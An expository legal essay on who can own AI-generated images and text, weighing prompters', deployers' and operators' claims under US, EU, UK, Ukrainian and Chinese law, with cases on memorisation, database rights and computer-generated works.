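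Lee is persuasive about prediction, to which the Office itself gave less weight in 2025, but less so about control. A low threshold of creativity sets how much a person must contribute, but a court must still determine what they contributed. The café owner may have shown a spark of creativity in combining a fox with jazz and autumn, but that could not make her the author of a waistcoat she first learned about from the finished picture. Choosing one poster out of four doesn't help her claim much either. Copyright protects selections such as anthologies, in which an editor chooses and combines several pieces, but the Kernochan Center argues that selecting a single output is not a creative act.

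The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman agrees that most simple ideas in prompts are free for anyone to use, but thinks the Office goes too far in ruling that prompts alone can never be enough. Copyright in a story can cover its plot, mood, setting and sequence of events as well as its sentences. Someone who types in a detailed plot might therefore own that plot as it appears in the model's story, even if the model supplied every sentence. Unrequested material in an output does not cancel protection for the rest. Sookman also thinks that a person who keeps rejecting results until one fits may show enough control, although the resulting copyright could be thin.

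His point about plots is the best objection to the Office's rule, because it follows from what the Office accepts elsewhere. The Office protects Kashtanova's drawing where it is visible in the output, and its other examples of this kind of input include a first-person story that a user uploads to have it rewritten in the third person. The difference between a story and a very long, detailed prompt can be slight, though a nine-word prompt about a fox is very different from both.

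In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court went further than Sookman. The user had refined an image with more than 150 prompts, and according to the National Law Review, the court treated them as evidence of his control and creativity.

To settle such disputes, Huang and colleagues want AI art software to record each prompt and result, along with how random each step was and how far the artist could have predicted the outcome. They also suggest that artists turn the randomness down to support their claims. But this could weaken a claim, because a model with little randomness tends to give its most generic answer, such as a plain resting cat, and in *Feist* the court denied protection to a telephone directory whose arrangement was entirely typical. Midjourney's founder has said that the system goes "to its favorites" when a prompt is vague, so a regular user could learn to predict those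 favourites without having chosen any of them.

Recording what the prompt changed would be more useful. Suppose the café owner's app made 100 posters from her full prompt and another 100 from the same prompt without the words "autumn mood". If leaves blow across 90 posters in the first group and five in the second, the difference comes from her words. If a warm glow appears in 95 posters of each group, it comes from the model. If a green waistcoat appears in four of each, it is chance. The test would separate her contribution from the operator's, but it would not show whether hers was an idea or an expression.

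### What the casino owns

If a generative model is like a slot machine, the most an operator can point to as its own is the model's tendencies. A casino sets how often each line should come up but doesn't choose the result of any one spin. Similarly, an operator that tunes its model towards warm light and tidy composition changes what the model's posters tend to look like. Copyright protects particular works, however, and claiming a tendency is close to claiming a method. The Kernochan Center raised this problem about prompters, arguing that a right in everything a prompt might produce would come near to copyright in a method of generating images, which the US statute excludes. The problem is worse for an operator, because its claim would extend to the results of every prompt that anyone types.

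The makers of real slot machines have a stronger claim to the results than AI operators do. Their artists drew the cherries and bells, and their designers could have listed all 8,000 lines before anyone pulled the lever. Under the arcade-game decisions, they could claim the artwork in any line, however random the spin. Randomness alone does not defeat a designer's claim. Cohen could not foresee AARON's paintings either, and Ginsburg and Budiardjo still consider him the author. The operator's difficulty is that it did not draw the elements of its model's outputs beforehand, as the slot machine's artists did.

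Removing the chance would not solve this, because even if Midjourney set the seed to 123 for everyone, no employee would have decided to include a waistcoat.

In *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, Motoarcă rejects the claims of programmers and developers. He argues that if current US law entitled anyone to the copyright, it would be the AI itself, but that for policy reasons the works should stay in the public domain for now. Courts have since continued to require a human author, which rules out copyright for the AI.

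In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the US Seventh Circuit denied an artist copyright in a wildflower display because a garden "owes most of its form and appearance to natural forces". The Copyright Office applies the case to prompters, and compares choosing among AI outputs to curating a "living garden". The comparison fits operators better. Like a gardener, an operator selects the material, prepares the conditions and then leaves a process to produce forms that nobody drew. Engineers influence training more than a gardener influences the weather, but an operator, unlike Kelley, has no particular output in mind.

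## Is a generative model a database and its output a search result?

Under the slot machine comparison, the operator can claim only its model's tendencies. A database would give it a stronger property claim. Companies spend heavily on building databases, some legal systems protect that investment, and a customer who runs a search receives part of what the company collected. If an image model is a database of pictures, the café owner searched it for a fox at a jazz night, and the operator can argue that the result came from its collection.

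Authors and music publishers also use the database comparison against operators. They argue that a model stores the works in its training data, so the operator hands out copies of other people's songs and books when someone asks for them.

### What the maker of a database owns

In the United States, *Feist* is an obstacle to the operator's claim because it held that effort alone earns no copyright. Feist, a publisher, had copied 1,309 listings from the directory of Rural, a Kansas telephone company, including four fakes that Rural had planted to catch copiers, and the Supreme Court found no infringement. A compiler can own the copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, but anyone may copy the facts themselves. Congress considered several bills in the 1990s to protect databases as such but passed none.

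The EU took the opposite course in 1996. Its Database Directive gives the maker of a database a separate right, which lasts 15 years and requires no creativity. A maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. This right is the closest European law comes to the idea that a company should own something because it paid for it. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU.

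The directive defines a database as a collection of "independent" materials that are systematically arranged and "individually accessible". The Court of Justice takes "independent" to mean that an item keeps its value when separated from the rest. In 2015 it accepted that the geographical details on a topographic map could pass this test, because they remain useful to someone who extracts them to make another map.

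A training dataset easily qualifies as a database, since each picture in it is as useful outside the set as inside. The model's weights do not qualify, because a single weight, such as 0.0173, carries no information about foxes or anything else on its own. An engineer can look up any weight but cannot open the file and delete one photographer's work, as a librarian deletes a record. To produce a picture of a fox, the computer starts with noise and uses a vast number of weights together.

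If the operator saved every poster its model produced in a searchable gallery, the gallery would be a database, but the operator would still have to show the right kind of investment. The British Horseracing Board failed to do so in its case against the bookmaker William Hill. The Board spent about £4 million a year on its racing database and employed some 80 people to run it. William Hill put the horses, times and courses for coming races on its website without a licence. In 2004 the Court of Justice held that investment in "obtaining" data covers the cost of seeking out and collecting existing data, not the cost of creating it. The Board decided which horses would run in each race, so the cost of drawing up those lists was a cost of creation. The English Court of Appeal ruled for William Hill the following year.

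On this reasoning, the money spent on training and running an image model goes into creating posters, so it gives the operator no right in a gallery of them. The line between creating and obtaining can be hard to draw. In 2013 the English Court of Appeal found that a company that paid people to record goals and other events at football matches was obtaining facts, because a goal happens whether or not anyone writes it down. An operator might say that its model likewise records patterns in existing pictures. That describes training better than output, because a picture of a fox in a green waistcoat did not exist until the model produced it.

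Even if the gallery were protected, the right would not stop the rival café from taking one poster. It covers taking a substantial part of a database, or repeatedly and systematically taking small parts, and taking one poster out of millions is neither. The EU also grants the right only to makers who are EU nationals or residents, or companies established there, so an American operator would need a European subsidiary that had made the investment.

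The EU has since narrowed the right for machine-generated data. Article 43 of its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, excludes data from connected products, such as cars and wind turbines that report on their own operation, and from the services linked to them. A poster-making app is not a connected product, so Article 43 does not settle the café owner's case. But if legislators had wanted to reward the owners of machines with a right in what the machines produce, they could have started with cars and turbines, whose data they instead excluded.

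A company without the database right can have more freedom to restrict copying by contract. PR Aviation, a Dutch business, ran a flight comparison website using data from Ryanair's site, whose terms prohibited automated copying. The case reached the Court of Justice on the basis that neither copyright nor the database right protected Ryanair's data. The Court held in 2015 that Ryanair could restrict copying by contract as it liked, subject to national law, because the freedoms that the directive guarantees to lawful users apply only to protected databases. An AI operator with no right in its outputs may likewise try to control them through its terms of service.

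### A report from a legal database

A Chinese court has considered a real search result of this kind. In September 2018 the Beijing law firm Feilin published an article on court cases in the film industry. Someone reposted it without the firm's name on a platform run by the internet company Baidu, and Feilin sued Baidu. Baidu argued that a legal database had generated the article automatically, so there was no copyright to infringe.

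The Beijing Internet Court decided the case in 2019. It compared Feilin's article with a report that the database software generated, found that the firm had written its own text, and protected that text. It did not protect the charts, which the software had drawn from the data. Baidu had to pay 1,000 yuan in damages and 560 yuan in costs.

The court's discussion of the automatic report in *Feilin v. Baidu* matters more to operators. The court thought the report had some originality in how it selected and analysed the cases, but held that a work needs a natural person as its author. The software's developer had not entered the search terms and had expressed nothing of its own in the report, and the user had only typed keywords. The report was therefore not a work, and neither could sign it as author.

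The court still did not want everyone to be free to use the report. It reasoned that the developer had already earned its reward by charging for the software, whereas the user had paid for the report and needed a reason to use and circulate it. It therefore gave the user some protected interest but did not say exactly how far that interest went.

This is a single first-instance decision, but its reasoning about the developer applies well to an AI operator, which also charges for access and leaves the request to somebody else. The operator's position is weaker in one way. The developer received nothing even though everything in the automatic report came from records in an organised database, whereas the café owner's fox did not come from a record unless the model had memorised it.

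### What models memorise

Researchers say a model has memorised a work when training leaves such a strong imprint of it on the weights that the model can reproduce it. Getting the work back out is called extraction. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay prompted by the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that parties, courts and scholars were talking past one another about what memorisation is and whether it happens. Researchers have since gathered plenty of evidence that it does.

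A generative model can memorise a text to varying degrees, whereas a database either contains it or does not. If a song's chorus is 50 word fragments long and a language model gives each correct fragment a 99% chance, it will produce the whole chorus in about 60% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰). At 90% per fragment, it will succeed about once in 200 attempts, and at 50%, less than once in a quadrillion.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, measured how much of several novels they could recover almost word for word from four commercial models released in 2025. Their results for two Harry Potter books were:

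| Model | *Sorcerer's Stone* (82,382 words) | *Goblet of Fire* (198,267 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 69% | under 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | under 0.1% |

For the first book, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked almost like a stored file. GPT-4.1 scored low, but its weights may hold much more of the novel than came out, because its output ended after only 4,315 words, and 3,182 of those matched the book. For *Goblet of Fire*, Grok 3 produced 25,679 words, of which 100 matched, whereas a database without the book would have returned nothing.

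These novels are also among the most copied in the world, whereas most works occur rarely in training data. De Bandt, a Belgian law firm, explains that a model tends to memorize the exact wording of a text that occurs often in that data.

Image models have even less room for copies. Stable Diffusion, an image model from the London company Stability AI, was trained on more than two billion captioned pictures, but its first public versions were files of about four gigabytes. That is less than two bytes per picture, and a single full-colour pixel normally takes three bytes. The model therefore cannot hold most of those pictures in recognisable form, though it can hold a few. In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images from the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and found about a hundred near-copies.

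Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain why it matters legally whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has defended AI companies, including Stability AI, in copyright suits, though he had no clients when the article appeared. If the weights contain a copy of a novel in the legal sense, then unless an exception applies, training produced an infringing copy and everyone who downloads the weights makes another, even if nobody ever asks the model for the novel. If the weights contain only information from which a computer can rebuild the novel on request, the output may infringe but the model probably does not.

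Extraction studies alone cannot show which of these descriptions is right. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) criticises many of them for blurring the difference between memorisation, a technical property of a system, and copying, a legal conclusion. Two courts had to decide the legal question within a week of each other in November 2025, and they reached opposite conclusions.

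### Munich and London

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, very simple prompts, such as a question about a song's refrain, made the model output the lyrics, and the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex.

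On 11 November 2025 the Munich court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models. In the law firm Taylor Wessing's (2025) translation, the judges considered that it could "remain open how memorization works in detail". The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA should have to identify the specific data in the model that made up each song. According to CMS, another law firm, the judges thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, since the model could still produce recognisable lyrics. The court upheld most of GEMA's claims but dismissed one about the songwriters' personal rights. OpenAI could still appeal when the court ruled.

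EU law's exception for text and data mining lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for patterns. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the Munich judges accepted that the exception covered the preparation of training data but not memorisation in the model. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that this stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the exception, because memorisation is an incidental effect of training. He has a point if courts extend the ruling to training in general, but his objection is harder to accept when a model returns lyrics in answer to a plain question, since a person can infringe copyright without meaning to.

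OpenAI also argued that its users were responsible because they had typed the prompts. De Bandt reports that the court disagreed, because the output depended largely on the model's architecture and training data, which OpenAI controlled. This ruling does not support an operator's claim that whoever determines the output should own it, because the court was deciding who had copied the lyrics. Similarly, a printer who runs off a pirated novel is responsible for the copies but does not become the novel's author.

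The London case came a week earlier. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. By the trial Getty had dropped its main claims about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in the United Kingdom. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* records that Getty's database right claim ended with them, so the court never ruled on how that right applies to AI training. Getty's remaining copyright argument was that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the United Kingdom and distributed there.

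Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. She found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). She did find some trade mark infringement, because early versions of the model had put imitations of Getty's watermarks on generated pictures. The model had learned the watermarks because they appeared on a great many training pictures, much as GPT-4.1 and competing models had learned Harry Potter.

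The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy from the moment Stability AI made it, regardless of what it could reproduce, whereas GEMA identified nine sets of lyrics and got the model to output them. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, stresses that the London finding rested on the evidence in the case, and a claimant who could extract a particular photograph from the weights would have different evidence. The courts' legal approaches do differ, however. The Munich judges looked at the model's output and considered the mechanism irrelevant, while the London judge looked at what the weights are.

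In July 2026 the same Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, in a case over six songs. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG pictures and MP3 music files, which discard some detail and still count as copies. They also found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting round its download restrictions. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that Suno may no longer produce close imitations of the six songs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that it must pay damages.

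The JPEG comparison fits a song that a model has memorised, but it is misleading about the rest of the model. Opening a JPEG file produces an approximation of one particular picture. Stable Diffusion can reproduce approximations of very few of the pictures it was trained on, but it can generate a vast number of new ones.

In London, the Court of Appeal will hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Courts in the United States have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data, but Lemley and Cooper write that the courts have yet to decide whether a model that memorised a work contains a copy of it. They expect judges to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, an outcome they call unsatisfying as policy. The legal status of the same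 weights could then depend on how much effort a court considers reasonable, whether that is a prompt asking for a refrain or thousands of attempts by a research team.

### When the output really is a search result

Some chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches the web or a document store when a question arrives and the language model writes an answer from the pages found. Google's Gemini uses this method for news. A Hungarian business called Like Company, which runs several websites, sued Google over answers that drew on its articles, and the case became the first on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice.

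Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, and the judges have yet to rule. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his advice that press publishers have no monopoly on the facts they report, so a chatbot may pass those on. In his view, whether an answer infringes depends on how the chatbot got the article, for instance by evading a paywall, and on whether the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. He considers the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against it.

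In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) thinks the text and data mining exception generally applies to training, which is in tension with the Munich court's narrower reading. But he treats the questions about training as hypothetical in this case, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he warns that some of his views on such matters are provisional.

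His approach to retrieval separates the content from the wording, as *Feist* does, and it gives the operator nothing to own. Anyone may use the facts in a retrieved answer, and the publisher owns any recognisable expression from the article. The system may have phrased the rest, but then the operator again has to identify a human author for it.

Most output does not come from a search, whether of the web or of memorised works. A database returns no results when asked for something it lacks, while a model makes something up. Lawyers who treated chatbots as legal databases have filed briefs citing cases that do not exist. The same ability to make things up makes an image model useful to the café owner, because no picture library is likely to stock a fox in a green waistcoat playing the double bass on a cobbled street.

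To claim the poster as part of its collection, the operator would have to argue that the model already contained this fox. If it did, an illustrator probably drew the fox, and the illustrator's rights would come first.

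## Does any law give the output to whoever owns or runs the machine?

An operator that cannot point to its own people's expression in the fox could still win if a law gave a machine's output to whoever owns or runs the machine. US law does not do this. The leading American case was a good test of the idea, because the claimant had built, owned and run the machine himself. Operators have stronger claims in the United Kingdom, Ukraine and China, but a company that only answers other people's prompts does not always benefit.

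### Thaler and the Creativity Machine

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system he named the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In May 2019 he applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner. On the form he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine".

The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human being had created it, and Thaler agreed that none had. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), he told the Office twice that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship". He objected that the human authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no support in the Copyright Act or the case law. He added that court opinions "from the Gilded Age", the era of the Oscar Wilde photograph, could not settle a question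 about computers.

Even if the machine was the author, Thaler still had to show that he owned the copyright. He relied on the rule for works made for hire, under which a company can be the author of its employees' work. He reasoned that the law therefore already accepted non-human authors, and that he was in the position of the machine's employer. The Copyright Office's Review Board replied that he and the machine had no contract. In 2023 a federal district judge gave the better answer that the rule passes a copyright to the employer, and this picture had never had one.

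The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", but Judge Patricia Millett found that many of its provisions make sense only if authors are human. For example, an author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and a machine cannot own property. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. A transfer needs a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their work. Machines appear in the Act only as equipment that people own, use and repair.

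The court admitted that no single item on this list is essential to authorship. In the nineteenth century, for example, American married women wrote books that qualified for copyright while the law barred them from owning it. The court relied on the provisions taken together and on history, since the Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act. The point about lifespans is the weakest, because the Act already sets a term that doesn't depend on an author's life. A work made for hire is protected for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

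Millett rejected the work-made-for-hire argument because the Act says an employer is "considered" the author. She read this to mean that a human being creates the work and the law instantly transfers the rights to the employer. If Congress had wanted companies to be authors in the full sense, she reasoned, it would have written that they "are" the author.

An AI company can own what its employees create, but it cannot claim the rights in a model's output by treating the model as an employee.

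Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the Creativity Machine. An operator would make much the same claim, but the court never considered it. Thaler had based his application on the statement that no human made the picture, and he first raised this second theory in the district court, which held that he had waived it. His brief to the appeals court challenged that finding in a single sentence, which was not enough. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* calls this the crucial question the case left open.

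Operators may also quote Millett's remark in the opinion that the human authorship requirement does not stop people from protecting works they make with AI, because the author can be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes too far in concluding that the requirement will have little practical effect because an applicant need only name a person. The court knew that the Office had refused applications that named a human author, including the one for the images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, and it declined to decide whether those refusals were right. Someone who created or operated a system might qualify as an author, but they would still have to show what they contributed to the picture.

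The court also declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. Unless it does, Congress could amend the Act to give operators copyright in purely machine-made output.

Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (quoted in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*). The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, advised the justices not to take the case. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), people on both sides of the debate had asked for a ruling to clarify the law. The Court turned the case down on 2 March 2026 without giving reasons. The refusal sets no precedent, so the D.C. Circuit's decision binds only the federal trial court in Washington.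 But the Seventh Circuit had already held in the wildflower case, *Kelley*, that authors must be human.

Thaler might have done better if he had named himself as the author from the start. His position was like Harold Cohen's with AARON, and no customer had typed a prompt that could support a rival claim. The operator of a commercial image model has millions of customers whose prompts could support one.

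### Britain's rule for works without an author

In the United Kingdom, a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work generated by a computer can have copyright even if it has no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. The copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer made the work, so a poster generated in December 2026 would be protected until the end of 2076.

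The rule's history supports operators' claims. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Lord Young, the trade secretary who took the bill through the House of Lords, called it the first copyright legislation in the world to deal specifically with AI. He wanted people to be able to invest in AI systems "with confidence". The government of the day also had weather maps and statistical data in mind, because these were valuable and it was unclear whether copyright covered them.

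The only well-known English judgment to apply the rule concerns *Pocket Money*, a coin-operated pub game of pool with cash prizes. Nova, the British company that made it, sued the makers of two rival pool games. David Jones, one of Nova's directors, had drawn the table, balls and cue on a computer and written the program. The program stored pictures of the cue at many angles and, as the player turned a knob, laid the right one over the picture of the table.

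In *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006), Mr Justice Kitchin of the England and Wales High Court decided who was the author of each composite picture on the screen. He thought it was Jones, either directly or, if the program had generated the picture, under section 9(3). Jones had made the necessary arrangements by devising the appearance of the game's elements and the rules for combining them, and by writing the program. The player had some influence on each picture, since the cue moved when he turned the knob, but the judge found that his input was "not artistic in nature" and that he had made none of the arrangements.

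Nova lost the case and its appeal because its rivals had taken only general ideas for a pool game. The ruling on authorship still looks like a precedent for operators, since it treated the person who built the system as the author, rather than the person who used it. But it has the same limit as the American arcade cases, because Jones had drawn every cue and ball beforehand. The café owner, unlike the pool player, also asked for a picture and chose its subject and mood.

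### Who arranged the poster?

If "necessary" means only that the poster would not exist without a person's efforts, all three parties qualify. The operator trained the model. The deployer built the app, signed up for access to the model and wrote the hidden instructions. The café owner decided that there should be a poster and described it. The company that supplied the electricity would also qualify, so a court would have to interpret the phrase more narrowly.

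The natural way to narrow the rule is to consider only the arrangements for this particular poster. The 1988 Act uses almost the same words to define the producer of a film or a sound recording. A film's producer is the person who organises the making of that film, not the company that built the camera. By this reasoning, the café owner made the arrangements for the fox poster, while the operator only made the arrangements for the image model.

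The UK government agrees with this result, saying that when a general-purpose AI system responds to a prompt, the author "will usually be the person who inputted the prompt". Courts do not have to follow the government's reading, and "usually" allows for exceptions. Suppose the app read the café's online calendar and made a poster for every event without being asked, using a prompt written by the deployer's staff. The deployer would then have the better claim, because the café owner would have done little more than subscribe.

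The operator could win in the same way by prompting its own model. Suppose its staff wrote a list of 10,000 themes and had the model make a poster for each one, to stock an online gallery. No customer would have arranged anything, so the operator could claim all 10,000 posters through its employees, including details that nobody chose, such as a waistcoat. It could then sue a café that copied one. In the United States, the café could copy the poster freely unless the staff had contributed expression of their own.

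In the United Kingdom, a short prompt makes it easier for the café owner to use section 9(3), because it helps to show that the poster has no human author, as the rule requires. The same prompt weakens her claim in the United States because it leaves so much to the system. If she had drawn the fox herself and asked the model only to tidy the lines, she would have ordinary copyright, which lasts until 70 years after her death.

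### An original work that nobody created

The rule may be unusable because it applies only to original works. In 2023 the Court of Appeal confirmed, in a dispute over software for options traders, that British courts apply the EU's test of originality, under which a work must bear its author's "personal touch". Section 9(3) covers only works without a human author, which can hardly bear anybody's personal touch.

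The problem was less obvious when Parliament passed the Act, because English judges then asked mainly whether a work had taken skill and labour, and a programmer's skill and labour could meet that test. Kitchin still used those terms in 2006, when he found that the pool player had contributed no "skill or labour of an artistic kind". The present test came later, and British courts kept it after the United Kingdom left the EU.

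The government thinks it unlikely that a court would hold that section 9(3) can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. But it admits that nobody knows how a court would define an original work by a machine. The UK branch of AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property specialists, has proposed asking whether the work would count as an intellectual creation if a human had made it. The fox poster would pass easily, as would most pictures from a modern image model. Shtefan (2025), in *Sui generis protection of AI-generated outputs in Ukraine*, objects that a machine has no personality for the work to reflect, so a court applying the test would be looking for something that does not exist. Her objection is fair in principle, but section 9(3) already requires courts to pretend that the work has an author, and the proposed test only extends that pretence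 to originality.

An operator that sued over its gallery would therefore take a serious risk. It would have to persuade a court to resolve a contradiction that has stood for years, and the defendant could argue that the posters have no copyright at all.

### Plans to repeal the rule

In December 2024 the UK government asked the public whether to keep, reform or remove the rule. The government preferred to remove it unless the responses showed that it did some good. The full consultation on copyright and AI drew 11,520 responses, fewer than half of which dealt with this part. Of the people who answered these questions in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the rule. Many worried that it helped machine-made works compete with human ones.

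The companies that might have defended the rule showed little interest. OpenAI told the government that removing the rule would not affect the company, because it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs". The government found very little evidence that anyone used the rule. In March 2026 it proposed removing the rule but promised to keep monitoring its use.

Section 9(3) nevertheless remains in force. The government set no timetable for repeal, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright*. In October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers the creative industries, wrote to a minister to ask who was now in charge of AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she complained that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it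 would take.

Repeal would affect text and pictures more than music and video. British law protects sound recordings and films separately, to reward investment in them, and does not require creativity. A recording of birdsong qualifies, and the government says that an AI-generated recording does too. If a model generates a jazz tune for the café's website, the tune itself may have no copyright after repeal, and a rival could hire a band to play it. The rival still could not copy the audio file. The right in the file would belong to its producer, who is again the person who made the necessary arrangements, so an operator would face the café owner's competing claim here as well.

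### Ireland, India, New Zealand and Hong Kong

Several other places have a version of the British rule. New Zealand's Copyright Act of 1994 and Hong Kong's Copyright Ordinance of 1997 use nearly identical words and the same 50-year term, so an operator there would face the same dispute over who made the arrangements. The Hong Kong government reviewed its rule in 2024 and proposed to keep it.

Ireland's Act of 2000 also gives authorship to the person who undertook the necessary arrangements, but the copyright lasts for 70 years from when the work first lawfully becomes available to the public. The clash with originality is harder to escape in Ireland than in the United Kingdom, because the British Parliament could write a special originality test for computer-generated works, while Ireland, as an EU member, has to follow the Court of Justice's test.

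Since the 1990s, India's Copyright Act has named as author of a computer-generated work "the person who causes the work to be created". This wording favours the café owner more than the British phrase does. An operator can say with some plausibility that it made arrangements for the poster, but it is odd to say that a company caused a poster it knew nothing about. The operator's claim would be stronger if its own staff had started the run.

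These rules have produced almost no case law. The UK government describes the equivalents abroad as "largely untested in the courts", so it is unclear how an Indian or Irish judge would apply them to a generative model's output.

### Ukraine's separate right

Ukraine's law comes closest to giving the output to the owner of the machine. Its copyright act, in force since 1 January 2023, creates a separate right in a "non-original object generated by a computer program". Because this right is not copyright, the holder does not have to show originality, which avoids the conflict in the British rule.

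The English text of Article 33 on WIPO Lex, the World Intellectual Property Organization's database of laws, sets two conditions. The object must differ from existing similar objects, and the program must have produced it without a person's direct participation. Shtefan, who works at a Ukrainian research institute for intellectual property, explains that giving the system an idea and instructions does not count as direct participation if the system determines the specific content. The café owner's poster would meet this second condition.

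The right can belong to the program's authors, their heirs, anyone who has acquired the rights in the program, or its lawful users. An operator qualifies because it owns the software. The deployer qualifies as a user of the image model, and the café owner could argue that she is a lawful user too, at least of the app. The article does not rank these claimants, but it allows a contract to decide who holds the right. Shtefan notes that an operator's licence terms could automatically assign the right in every output to the operator and leave the customer with only permission to use it.

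The right covers the same commercial uses as copyright and lasts for 25 years, counted from the 1 January after the program generates the object. A poster generated in December 2026 would be protected until the end of 2051. The right does not require registration.

One serious obstacle for an operator is that when a program uses protected works to generate an object, the holder has the right only if it respects the rights of those works' owners. The article refers to works used "in the process of generating" the object, which a court might limit to material that the system draws on when it makes the poster, such as a photograph that the café owner uploads. If the court also counted the pictures from training, an operator that had trained its model without the illustrators' permission could lose the right in everything the model makes. Shtefan adds that there is currently no way to determine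 which data a system used for a given output, so an operator might find it hard to prove that it had complied.

The condition that the object must differ from existing ones is vague as well. Shtefan asked an image generator for the Mona Lisa with white hair. The generator also reshaped her nose, cheeks and chin and raised the contrast, so the picture differed from Leonardo's, but it is hard to see why anyone should have a 25-year monopoly on it. The article has no exclusions either. A telephone directory a person compiled without much investment gets no protection in Ukraine, but the same directory would qualify if a program had generated it.

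Ukraine's intellectual property office has begun to register works that contain AI-generated material, according to The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024). No court had applied Ukraine's right in such material by the time Shtefan published her article in 2025.

### Tencent's robot reporter

China has no special rule for computer-generated works, but a company that ran a writing program has won a case there under ordinary copyright law. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, developed Dreamwriter, a program that writes financial news. On 20 August 2018, Dreamwriter produced a report on the Shanghai stock market within two minutes of the market's close. Another company, Yingxun, put the report on its own website the same day, including the closing line in which Tencent stated that its robot Dreamwriter had written the article automatically.

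The Tencent company that sued had not developed the software. According to a WIPO summary, a Beijing subsidiary wrote Dreamwriter and gave a Shenzhen subsidiary an exclusive licence to run it in China, under which the Shenzhen company would own the articles. A team there chose and formatted the data, set the conditions that would trigger an article, selected the templates and the stock of phrases, and trained the part of the system that checked the text.

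Yingxun could argue that no human did anything during the two minutes in which the article was generated. The Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen accepted this, but held in December 2019 that the creative process included the team's earlier preparations. Tencent's team had made its choices before the article was written rather than during the writing, as an ordinary writer does, and the court thought this made no difference to originality. China IP Law Update's *Shenzhen Court Rules AI-Generated Articles are Entitled to Copyright Protection* (2020) reports that the court treated the article as the work of Tencent as a company. Chinese law allows this when people create a work under a company's direction and on its behalf. Yingxun had to pay 1,500 yuan, about $216 (China Daily's figure, in *Copyright law covers writing by AI programs, rules court*).

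The Shenzhen decision is in tension with *Feilin v. Baidu*, in which the Beijing Internet Court had found earlier that year that an automatic report from a legal database was not a work. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Court Backs Copyrights for AI-Created Works* (2020) presents the Shenzhen ruling as the first clear statement that such output can have copyright. The facts explain much of the difference. In the Beijing case, the software's developer and the user who typed the keywords were separate parties. In Shenzhen, one team was in effect both operator and prompter, since it had prepared the software for a particular kind of article, supplied the data and decided when it should write.

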